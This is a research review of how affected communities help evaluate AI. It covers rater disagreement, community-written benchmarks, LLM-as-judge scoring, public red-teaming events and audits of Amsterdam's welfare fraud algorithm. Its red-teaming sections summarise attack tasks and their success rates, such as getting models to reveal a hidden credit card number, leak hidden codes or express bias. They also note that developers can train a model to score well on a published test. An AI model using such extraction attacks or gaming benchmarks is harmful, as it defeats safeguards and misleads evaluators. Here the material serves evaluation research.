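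People with the most relevant experience can disagree just as much. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four people with experience of disability judged 525 answers from Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Two of the four judged each answer, and they disagreed on 27.2% of the answers. Agreement beyond chance averaged 0.31. It was among the highest for physical dangers, such as telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check an egg. It was low for answers that ignored a disability when it mattered (0.18) and close to zero for pity (0.09).

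Some of this was a difference in threshold. When the same four people rated how harmful the prompts were on a five-point scale, the typical score ranged from 2 for one person to 4 for another, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. Experience mattered too, since each gave the highest ratings to categories connected with their own disability. Their experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, but the test also included questions about hearing and speech, so a Deaf rater might have changed some of the results.

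Members of the same community can also judge harm differently depending on their country. In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), disabled people in India rated a set of comments as more ableist on average (6.98) than disabled people in the United States did (6.47). But the Indian raters interpreted some remarks as sincere encouragement because they paid more attention to what the speaker meant.

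For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), researchers asked community members whether they would report posts containing slurs that some members have reclaimed, both if the author belonged to the community and if the author did not. Members differed in their attitudes, and the author's identity could change a person's answer. A chatbot belongs to no community, so it is unclear which answer should apply to it.

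Professionals may not be able to settle such disputes, because they also disagree with one another. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers about mental health from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality they were rating, while researchers commonly want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal.

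Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One put immediate safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. If one of them rates an answer 1 out of 5 and another rates it 5, the average is 3, an acceptable rating that neither of them gave. The study included no patients, so it cannot show whether people who have lived through a crisis would agree with any of the three.

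Averaging can also hide the views of a whole group. Suppose 100 people rate an answer and ten of them belong to the community it describes. If eight of those ten and nine of the other 90 call it harmful, the overall rate is 17%, and a developer would probably pass the answer. Reporting the two groups separately, at 80% and 10%, would reveal the problem. An average for one community can also hide the views of a smaller group within it, for example if only Deaf people object to an answer and a developer looks at the average for all disabled people.

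A tie-breaker does not remove the difficulty, because one person's judgement can then have a large effect on the result. In Kim and colleagues' disability study, a fifth person with red-teaming expertise decided the 143 disputed answers and called 57 of them harmful. These made up 46% of all the answers finally labelled harmful. Weidinger and colleagues handled disputes more openly. When two raters gave very different ratings, a third read both explanations and wrote their own, and the researchers kept all three ratings. Kim and colleagues will publish their prompts and the models' answers but not the individual ratings, to protect their annotators' privacy. This is understandable with only four annotators, but other researchers cannot check whose objections the fifth person overruled.

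## AI tests written or corrected by communities

In most of the experiments on harmful output, researchers chose the material and community members judged it. Community members can also help write the test, which lets them raise problems the researchers had not thought of. Researchers usually collect people's concerns, turn them into questions or a scoring guide, apply these to AI models, and then ask the community whether the scores look right. Some of what people said can get lost at any step.

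### Collecting what people have experienced

In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes about them had harmed them. The researchers extracted 182 statements from the written answers, such as that LGBTQ+ people are sinful. They combined these with names and nine identities to make sentences, and paired each sentence with a matching one about straight or cisgender people. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it treats the sentence about LGBTQ+ people as more likely. An unbiased model would score 50, and the 20 models they tested averaged 66.5.

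Most of the test's 45,540 pairs repeat one of the 182 statements with a different name or identity, so the survey contributed less than that number suggests. The test scores each identity separately, whereas some earlier tests treated being queer as a single yes-or-no attribute. Average scores ranged from 60 for "queer" to 76 for "asexual". However, the researchers took the identities from an existing list, so this detail did not come from the survey alone. They also did not count how many of the 182 statements were missing from earlier tests.

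For *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023), Dev, Goyal and colleagues asked students at public universities in four regions of India to type in stereotypes they knew, each as a group and a trait. The 655 usable responses produced more than 2,000 stereotypes, over 1,000 of them new. For two earlier collections, researchers or a language model had proposed the pairs, and people had only judged whether each was a real stereotype. Those collections covered 27 identities in total, and the survey added about 500. For the 17 state identities that appeared in both the survey and the earlier collections, the survey added more than 140 stereotypes to the existing 33.

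The new stereotypes also exposed more bias. The researchers gave models pairs of sentences such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and "The alcoholic person bought a cake". The first doesn't mention drinking, so a model that infers the second from it is relying on a stereotype. With the earlier regional stereotypes alone, four models made this mistake in 6–9% of cases. Adding the new ones raised the figure to 11–16%, so the models must have made it more often with the new stereotypes than with the old ones.

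This is some of the best evidence that community input can fill gaps in a test. But the survey used an open question as well as new people, and sociologists who answered the same question might also have added hundreds of stereotypes. The students were not always the people affected. Those who reported the stereotype that north-eastern Indians are Chinese all lived in other regions, and the survey did not reach the North East. It was in English, and 92.5% of respondents were aged 18 to 24.

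Samiksha, a larger Indian project, collects questions that people might ask a chatbot. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot on health. The researchers interviewed five civil-society organisations, grouped the organisations' concerns into eight topics and a catch-all category, and paid 15 speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam to write 810 questions. One writer asked whether papaya leaves help against dengue. Another asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a newborn immediately but hospital doctors prevent it. Medical benchmarks mostly use exam questions, which rarely cover such conflicts between relatives and doctors.

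The researchers' examples influenced the writers. An example about snakebites led to several questions about rat bites, and the papaya question may have come from an example about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit. The questions also tended to be less urgent than those people ask in practice. Questions from real chatbot logs could have corrected this, but the researchers left them out of the evaluation because many made little sense outside the original conversation. All 15 writers used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school, so the test may be less informative about the poor and rural patients whom some of the organisations serve.

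### Turning concerns into a scoring guide

A test also needs rules for what counts as a good answer. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules for AI-generated pictures of six objects. Ten blind or low-vision people in the UK discussed guide canes and braille notetakers, which are electronic devices for reading and writing braille. Nine people from Tamil Nadu discussed the board game Pallanguzhi and the Mridangam, a drum. Eight people from Kerala discussed the white and gold Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

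Participants considered 10 or 16 images of each object, with spoken descriptions for blind participants. They said whether each image could represent the object in public and explained why, then named the features that mattered most. The researchers turned these answers into 48 yes-or-no criteria, with five to ten for each object. A guide cane, for example, must have white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not have a curved handle or look like a wooden walking stick. An image passes only if it meets every criterion for its object.

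For comparison, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4o to write guides. Its notetaker guide required a screen for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its drum guide left out the black circles on the drumheads, which are essential to the sound. But its saree guide largely matched the participants' version. The participants clearly knew things that were missing from GPT-4o's guides, though a newer model, a braille teacher or a professional drummer might also do better than GPT-4o.

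The researchers dropped criteria that participants disagreed about, such as whether a cane could have red tape. They learned in the workshops that a red band often means the user is deaf as well as blind. GPT-4o's guide had wrongly required one on every cane. Leaving out disputed features avoids imposing one person's view on everyone, but Johnson and colleagues accept that it can also favour the dominant view within a community, perhaps disadvantaging a small group such as deafblind people.

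In the Samiksha pilot, the test format excluded some of the civil-society organisations' advice. They said a good health chatbot should begin by asking for details that people often leave out, but the test allowed only one question and one answer. The researchers reduced the advice to four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. A chatbot that sensibly asked how long a child had been vomiting could therefore lose marks for an incomplete answer.

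### Letting a language model do the scoring

Developers want tests they can rerun cheaply, so researchers often ask a language model to apply the guide. Johnson and colleagues used five image models to generate 300 new images, 50 of each object. The researcher who had led the work on each object's guide scored that object's images by hand, and GPT-4o scored them too. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how often a program that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher.

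| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if every image were rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

Most of the images were bad, so a program that rejected every image would have at least matched GPT-4o's 78–88% agreement with the researcher for five of the six objects. That program would never have found a good image, whereas GPT-4o recognised 87% of the good saree images. However, about three-quarters of the notetaker images that GPT-4o passed had failed the researcher's check.

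GPT-4o was reliable on simple features. Its judgments matched the researcher's 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but only 39% of the time on whether the dots formed valid braille. Many of the criteria it handled badly were highly important to participants, so automatic scoring can undo much of the benefit of asking them.

People also had trouble applying the guides. A second researcher, who had not worked with the participants, agreed with the first on only 64% of the cane images. The second researcher took "sections that are a white color" to mean at least two, while the first accepted one. They also differed over what counted as "heavy" embellishment on a saree. They agreed on every boat image, but only because both rejected all 50. Clearer wording and example pictures would probably help.

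The Samiksha pilot found a wider gap between people and machines. Twenty-three people and two language models rated health answers from three language models. The correlation between human and machine scores was about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, while the two machines' scores correlated with each other at 0.40. Hamna and colleagues conclude that language models cannot replace human raters here. They may be right, but inconsistent human ratings would also lower the correlation, and it is hard to tell how much people agreed with one another because the researchers combined their ratings into a single reference.

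A later study, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), included the comparison that the pilot lacked. It used another set of Indian questions, with every answer rated by three people. For whether the language was acceptable, the correlation between machines and people was 58% as high as that between two people. The figure was 66% for whether the answer made things up and 88% for whether it met the stated requirements of the task, which is easier to check.

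The machines' scores for language and made-up content agreed with one another about as closely as people's scores did. A developer who saw only the machines' scores could therefore mistake their agreement for accuracy. Averaging scores from more machines did not help, because the machines shared the same tendencies.

### Taking the scores back to the community

Johnson and colleagues tested their guides by using them to score the 84 workshop images and comparing the results with what most participants had said about each one. The scores matched the majority view for about 85% of the images, while rejecting every image would have matched it for 71%. However, the guides came from participants' comments on these same images, so the result may overstate how well they would work on new ones. Participants also disagreed among themselves about a third of the images. The researchers acknowledge that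 a stronger check would ask new participants about new images.

After the pilot, Samiksha grew to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six fields. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that helped to design Samiksha, says in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* that the organisers took a sample of the community's ratings back to experts and civil-society organisations, who broadly agreed with them. It gives no agreement rate. Because this check relies on experts to confirm the community's judgement, it also can't show that the community noticed something the experts had missed.

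Students in the United States had a more direct chance to correct an existing measure. In *When Youth Enter The Chat*, Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026) had built a system that uses GPT-5.1 to label each sentence students say in maths lessons, for example as a question, a claim or off-task talk. Six current or former educators labelled five transcripts by hand to check it. The researchers then calculated each label's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels and is 1 when there are neither. After some revisions, the scores were 0.95 for questions, 0.82 for off-task talk, 0.76 for claims and only 0.47 for disagreements.

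A researcher then showed four eighth-graders the labels on their own conversations. The students accepted most of the labels, but one girl, Ximena, objected to "Math pisses me off" being labelled off-task, because "I was talking about math but not in a good way". She and a boy called Diego both rejected the label "claim" for moments when they were counting aloud. When Diego told a classmate that he felt the answer was 28 "for some reason", GPT-5.1 labelled this as a claim and a disagreement. Diego said it was a guess and asked, "There's no guess?"

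The most useful finding is that the list of labels had none for a guess. Comparing GPT-5.1's labels with the educators' could not have revealed this, because the educators had to use the same list. Finding the counting mistakes is less impressive, because the written definition of a claim already excluded counting and a teacher could have caught them. Ximena's complaint is about what "off-task" should mean. She had an obvious interest in the answer, but a teacher who saw the label could wrongly conclude that she had stopped working.

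The students did not change the measures, as far as the researchers report. They had no part in writing the original list, and the revisions that raised the F1 scores came before they saw any labels. The researchers did not ask teachers to review the same excerpts, so it is unclear how many of the objections only a student would have raised. A researcher who sat in the classroom noticed another gap without the students' help. One boy rarely spoke but worked diligently on his own, and a measure of talk would make him look uninvolved.

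### Ageing, transfer and training to the test

Tests go out of date as models improve. Felkner and colleagues tested models with up to 7.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when many models in use had hundreds of billions. In the image study, the newest model, GPT Image-1, already passed nine times out of ten on the guide cane and eight out of ten on the board game, but it failed every time on the racing boat. Language changes too, so a list of insults or identities from 2023 may miss those that people use now.

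A scoring guide should last longer than a fixed set of questions, because researchers can apply it to each new model's pictures and the things it describes, such as a traditional drum, change slowly. The best way to update questions and stereotypes is to ask people again. The Samiksha pilot took about three months, so yearly updates seem feasible, though each one needs more of people's time. Researchers can still use a test that every current model passes to check whether a later model has got worse.

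Another objection is that a test from one community may not suit another. Johnson and colleagues warn that people in Tanzania might want different criteria for a guide cane from people in the UK. The LGBTQ+ survey had mostly American respondents and too few older, Black and Hispanic people. The usual reply is that others can copy the method even if they cannot reuse the questions. *UPDESH* (2025), a project to create training data for Indian languages, repeated Samiksha's procedure and collected 4,399 questions in 11 languages about health, education, finance and law. The Collective Intelligence Project also reports a small version in Sri Lanka. These examples show that other teams can follow the procedure, but not that their tests catch failures that expert tests would miss.

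Nobody could hold workshops with thousands of communities about every object a model might draw. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking a language model for a first draft and working closely with people only where they find serious faults in the draft. This would save a lot of time, but a draft could steer people just as the snakebite example did. Researchers can also write local tests themselves. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) describes six datasets on risks specific to India, which researchers compiled in consultation with native speakers. This approach is probably quicker than surveying hundreds of students, and a direct comparison could show how much it misses.

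Developers can also train a model to do well on a published test without fixing the underlying problem. Felkner and colleagues did not train on the test itself, but their results show how misleading a good average can be. They gave 16 models extra training on tweets about LGBTQ+ topics, and the average score fell from 66.5 to 49.5, almost exactly the ideal of 50. But half of the models ended below 50, including one at 36.7, and another model was still at 70.3. The average distance from 50 fell from 16.5 points to 7.5, a much smaller improvement than the average score suggests. The researchers say it is unclear what a score below 50 means.

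Training on the published sentences could be worse, because a model might learn to treat those sentences evenly and still express the same prejudice in other words. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some questions secret and regularly adding new ones. The *UPDESH* team used its questions to compare versions of its models, which is sensible, but a developer who picks the version with the best score needs fresh questions for the final check. Felkner and colleagues and Dev and colleagues warn that their tests can reveal a stereotype but cannot show that a model is free of stereotypes. A bad score is therefore a good reason to delay a release, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model is safe for the community that helped write the test.

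## Public red-teaming events, bounties and user audits

Samiksha's pilot needed three months of interviews and question-writing. It is quicker to open a system to anyone who turns up, give each person an hour, and have judges decide which reported failures are real. This attracts many more testers, but organisers know less about who they are, and few may belong to a community the system affects.

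Bounties, which reward people for reporting faults, are an idea borrowed from computer security. Twitter was early to try them for AI, running its first "algorithmic bias bounty" in 2021, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). It invited people to look for harmful biases in the algorithm that cropped users' pictures.

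### Two and a half days in Las Vegas

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to break language models from eight companies. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists them as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Humane Intelligence organised the event with SeedAI and AI Village. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each person had 50 minutes and chose from 21 tasks, and that seven judges scored the results. The tasks included getting a model to do a sum wrong, invent a law, reveal a hidden credit card number or call one group of people less valuable than another.

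The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45%, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42%.

The acceptance rate varied widely by task. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of attempts to make a model produce faulty maths and 61% for false geography, but only 24% for calling a group less valuable and 20% for excusing human rights violations. Questions that contained a false claim worked better than well-known hacking tricks. This matters because ordinary users can easily include a false claim in a question by accident.

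In most of the misinformation tasks, the judges could accept only errors they could confirm on Wikipedia. This gave them a quick, independent standard, but it would exclude a mistake about one town's housing rules that only tenants and local officials would recognise.

Some testers came from communities with a particular stake in AI. *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) mentions more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. SeedAI also flew in 220 students. The organisers' slides do not report these groups' results separately, so they cannot show whether the Greenwood residents found anything the hackers missed.

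It is also unclear what the companies did with the results. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the organisers' summary, reports that the conversations became a dataset developers could use as a benchmark. The dataset does not label conversations by company. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had added safety layers. The summary suggests uses for the data but does not describe any fixes the companies made.

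The 2024 successor had stricter rules. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* explains that a flaw had to be a significant violation of the model card, the developer's published description of the model, and that testers had to show their prompt was statistically likely to cause it. The statistical requirement rules out flukes but favours people who know some statistics, and the model card requirement lets the developer define what counts as a failure through its own document.

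### Nine countries and four models

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 to look for cultural prejudice in versions of SEA-LION, Claude, Aya and Llama. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two rounds. In the first, 54 people from nine Asian countries came to Singapore. Most were experts in languages, culture or society whom partner institutes had helped choose. A month later, 308 people from seven countries took part online. Participants did not know which model they were testing.

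| | Answers flagged by testers | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

IMDA cautiously takes the gap between 49% and 67% as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. That may be right, but IMDA's staff scored the English answers, while an annotator from each country scored those in that country's language. These annotators seem to have belonged to the same small national groups as the testers, since IMDA's figure of about 30 accepted answers per person fits 45 testers better than 54. Testers had also had some practice by the time they started the regional part, and they could reuse their prompts from the English part.

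The scoring system also affected how many prompts testers used. They earned three points for succeeding with one prompt, one point for succeeding with three and nothing for taking longer. This was reasonable, because single questions are easier to turn into a benchmark. IMDA reports that 86% of the accepted failures took only one prompt and concludes that bias is easy to elicit, but the scoring makes this figure a poor measure of how soon bias appears in ordinary conversations.

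The best evidence that local people added something comes from the workshops before the testing. IMDA started from the categories in an American benchmark, and the Indian participants added caste, which the benchmark lacked. Vietnamese participants pointed out that prejudice in their country often favours older people over younger ones, the reverse of what a Western tester might look for. But most participants were academics and other professionals, and people at the bottom of the caste system might have raised different problems.

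Testers and organisers sometimes disagreed about what counted as bias. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged the answer for leaving out other regions, but IMDA thought it might be reasonable, since many people look for a partner from a similar background. Other testers made a model choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA suspected that the models may have picked whichever group was named first, which testers could have checked by reversing the order.

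IMDA recommended that developers use more representative data and tell users which languages a model handles badly. It does not report that any of the four developers changed a model as a result. It planned to build benchmarks from the data and automate more of the work, because human testing and annotation had taken so many resources. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, whose authors include organisers of the exercise, however, calls the approach scalable for most countries that develop AI.

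IMDA's second challenge, in January 2026, avoided the problem of judging. More than 80 invited testers from 14 countries tried to extract hidden codes from simulated AI applications, and an attempt succeeded only if it revealed the code. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt of 22–48% in English and 26–59% in regional languages, depending on the type of attack. For one of the four types, the English versions were easier to break. Hidden codes work well for testing whether a system leaks data, but they can't test whether an answer is degrading.

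### Tools for ordinary users

A red-teaming event lasts only a few days, and each tester sees only a few answers. In *End-User Audits*, Lam and colleagues (2022) built IndieLabel, a tool to help one person investigate a whole system. They tried it on Perspective API, a widely used program that scores comments for toxicity.

The user first labels a small number of comments. IndieLabel then predicts how that person would label thousands more, much as a film site predicts what a viewer will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. It bases these predictions on Perspective's training data, which records how individual raters labelled comments. It then shows the topics where the predicted labels differ most from Perspective's scores. The user reviews examples and writes a report.

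Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that formal audits had already identified, as well as some that had received less attention, such as Perspective's failure to flag veiled forms of hate. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says nobody had raised the second group of problems before. The paper more cautiously calls them "underreported", which leaves open whether experts had missed them or merely written less about them.

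The study shows that lay people, given suitable help, can find patterns and not only single bad answers. It did not compare them with experts using the same tool for the same time, so it cannot show who would have found more. The predictions may also be poor for people whose views are rare among the original raters, and these may be the most important people to include in an audit. A difference between Perspective's score and one user's opinion is not necessarily a failure, since another user may agree with the score.

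*WeAudit* (2025) presents a similar tool for generative AI, which its developers studied with users and industry AI practitioners. Involving practitioners makes sense because a report is of little use if the people who could fix the problem can't understand or act on it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design in which AI agents help at each step. They suggest what to try, point out possible failures, draft the report and combine many people's findings on a dashboard for practitioners.

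An AI agent that lists possible failures could save volunteers a lot of time, but seeing the list first may make their findings more alike. An agent that combines reports could also obscure a problem that only two people mentioned.

Auditing tools also have to suit the people using them. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a paper on designing such tools with teachers in Hawaiʻi, observes that companies often rely on general crowdworking platforms for user audits, and that these platforms may not work best. It finds that researchers have paid less attention to tools for particular communities and the harms those communities experience.

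### How instructions steer testers

Organisers have to tell testers what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording of these instructions matters. It took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI model followed each version to attack five models, including itself, and a different model judged whether the attacks had worked.

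| Instructions | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| With examples of harmful behaviour | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the success of attacks almost as much as the model under attack did. Changing the harm typically altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the model by a factor of 1.31. Naming a more specific physical harm made attacks less successful. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best and the moderately specific ones worst.

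The results for examples and definitions are less certain than the table suggests. Some of the five original instructions had examples and others didn't, but another difference between them could explain the gap. More importantly, all the testers were AI models. People might ignore instructions they find dull, or draw on experiences that the instructions don't cover. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations cannot replace a study with people.

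The Singapore exercise suggests that people follow examples too. The testers' handbook included sample prompts that made a model choose between two people in one word. Several of the failures IMDA later published came from similar prompts, which asked for a city or region with no explanation. Testers might have written such prompts without the examples, but nobody can tell because they all received the same handbook.

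Instructions can also exclude a type of failure from a test entirely. If organisers ask only about physical danger, a tenant who notices bad advice about eviction may have nowhere to report it. Feffer and colleagues therefore argue that an exercise can't show a system is free of harms that testers weren't asked to look for, and that organisers should publish their instructions with their results. Organisers could also set aside some time for testers to look for whatever worries them, as IMDA did with an open category.

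### Why submissions are not a detection rate

A large number of accepted reports sounds like a thorough test, but it cannot give a detection rate while the total number of failures is unknown. The percentages from these events measure something else, and they change a great deal with what the organisers divide by:

| Event | Successes | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,702 | 6,384 submissions | 42% |
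| DEF CON 2023 | 2,702 | 17,469 conversations | 15% |
| Singapore 2024, in person | 1,335 | 2,209 flagged answers | 60% |
| Gray Swan 2025 | 62,000 | 1,800,000 attempts | 3% |

The last row comes from a month-long public contest held with the UK's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, published the counts. The Singapore figure leaves out every answer that testers did not think worth flagging, so the contest's 3% does not mean that its models were 20 times safer than those in Singapore. IMDA itself wrongly writes that 56% of "all prompts" about race, religion and ethnicity in English produced bias, when 56% is the share of flagged answers.

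Many successful attacks repeat earlier ones. The Gray Swan contestants tried to make 22 models misbehave in 44 ways, which gives 968 combinations of model and behaviour. At least 61,000 of the 62,000 successes must have repeated a combination that somebody had already broken. Repeats are evidence that a failure is easy to trigger, but they reveal little about how many other failures remain. If a chatbot has 100 failures, a crowd that sends in 1,000 correct reports about ten of them has a detection rate of 10%, while a small group that sends in 60 reports about 40 of them has a rate of 40%.

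Testers at DEF CON also divided their effort unevenly, with 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights. A low count of failures on the second task could mean that the models did well or that few people tried. The formula for how many failures a group of testers finds cannot show which, because it requires each tester's chance of finding a given failure, which the published counts do not include.

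An acceptance rate depends on both the testers' caution and the judges. The winner at DEF CON had 21 of 24 submissions accepted, about twice the average rate, perhaps partly because they submitted only the clearest cases. A rejected report might be a false alarm, or the judge might have missed something that the tester understood. In Singapore, the rates differed greatly between countries, which IMDA attributed to testers and annotators having their own ideas of what bias is.

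Organisers could solve part of the problem by logging every attempt, grouping reports of the same failure and publishing results for each community separately. *STAR* came closer to this by giving members of a targeted group and outsiders equal numbers of attempts. To learn whether a public event finds what experts miss, organisers would also need to give a separate expert team the same models and the same amount of time.

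### Products already in use

Most of these tests came after release. CyberScoop describes the DEF CON models as currently on the market, although a few were research versions. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* likewise says that its three exercises, including Singapore's, tested production models. For one exercise, held at a security conference in 2024, the organisers picked testers from the 30 top scorers in the NIST qualifying round, which had enrolled 457 people. Choosing testers by score is a good way to find skilled attackers, but it is unlikely to find the people a system affects most.

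Users also audit products without an organiser. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) collected 15 cases in which users noticed and investigated bias in products such as image search, machine translation and credit scoring. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that some audits of this kind led large companies to change an algorithm or stop using it. User audits have a clearer record of results than the DEF CON or Singapore events, perhaps because a public complaint about a live product embarrasses its owner. But complaints that nobody noticed are much less likely to be collected, and even the successful audits came after the algorithm had begun to affect people.

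Testing after release has the advantage that people are using the system for their own purposes. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a platform on which members of a community donate their chatbot conversations and record what they wanted and whether they got it. This can reveal failures that no organiser would have thought to put on a task board.

A developer can still use such findings before the next release. If users show that one version gives bad advice about eviction, the developer can test the next version with the same questions and reworded ones. This would catch old failures that persist or return, but new ones would still reach the public unless someone looked for them before release.

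## Case reports from welfare, child protection and other public systems

People who need welfare can't apply to another city instead, and parents can't opt out of a child-protection inquiry, whereas testers in Las Vegas could leave a chatbot after 50 minutes. Governments that use software in these decisions sometimes consult the people affected before launch, and journalists or campaigners sometimes obtain the data to check the software afterwards. Both happened in Amsterdam, so benefit recipients' objections can be compared with what the system later did.

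### How Amsterdam's Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send anything suspicious to the city's investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and payments may be late as a result. In more than half of these cases, they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a program to select which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

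Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of MIT Technology Review's story, reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, so catching a mistake early can keep them out of debt.

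Amsterdam had good reasons to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city itself had once used a scorecard that treated gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as signs of risk.

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and its designers tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that let staff see which facts led to a score.

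### What the benefit recipients objected to

The Participation Council was a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives who advised the city on welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop.

The city's account on its research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The council thought it was discriminatory to treat facts such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It thought that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate, and in its letter it put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. It also objected to the city using algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control.

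The city responded to the first objection by removing age and other variables that might discriminate. It says it also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said that the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

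The city's data scientists had included age in the model and removed it after the council complained. This is the best evidence that the council found something experts missed, though it is unclear whether the other reviewers had seen the same list of variables. The city doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the model with and without age, so it isn't known how much unfairness the removal prevented.

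The complaint about democratic control turned out to be justified, and no bias test would have revealed the problem. A year after the council's letter, members of the elected city council learned about Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing councillors about the system instead of asking them to vote on it.

### How the city tested for bias

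The city's analysts ran the first model in May 2022, two months after the council asked them to stop. They used applications from the previous year. Investigators checked the ones the model flagged, but this had no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

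"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the rates for the first model, from which the counts in this table follow:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Did not need investigating | 530 | 403 |
| **Wrongly flagged as a share of:** | | |
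| All applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first two percentages make the model look unfair to non-Dutch applicants, and the last makes it look unfair to Dutch ones. The measures conflict because investigators thought 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. When groups differ in this way, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose the first measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations.

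That choice required only a view about which kind of mistake matters most, not statistical training, so it would have been a good one to put to the Participation Council. The city's summary of the council's advice doesn't mention the choice.

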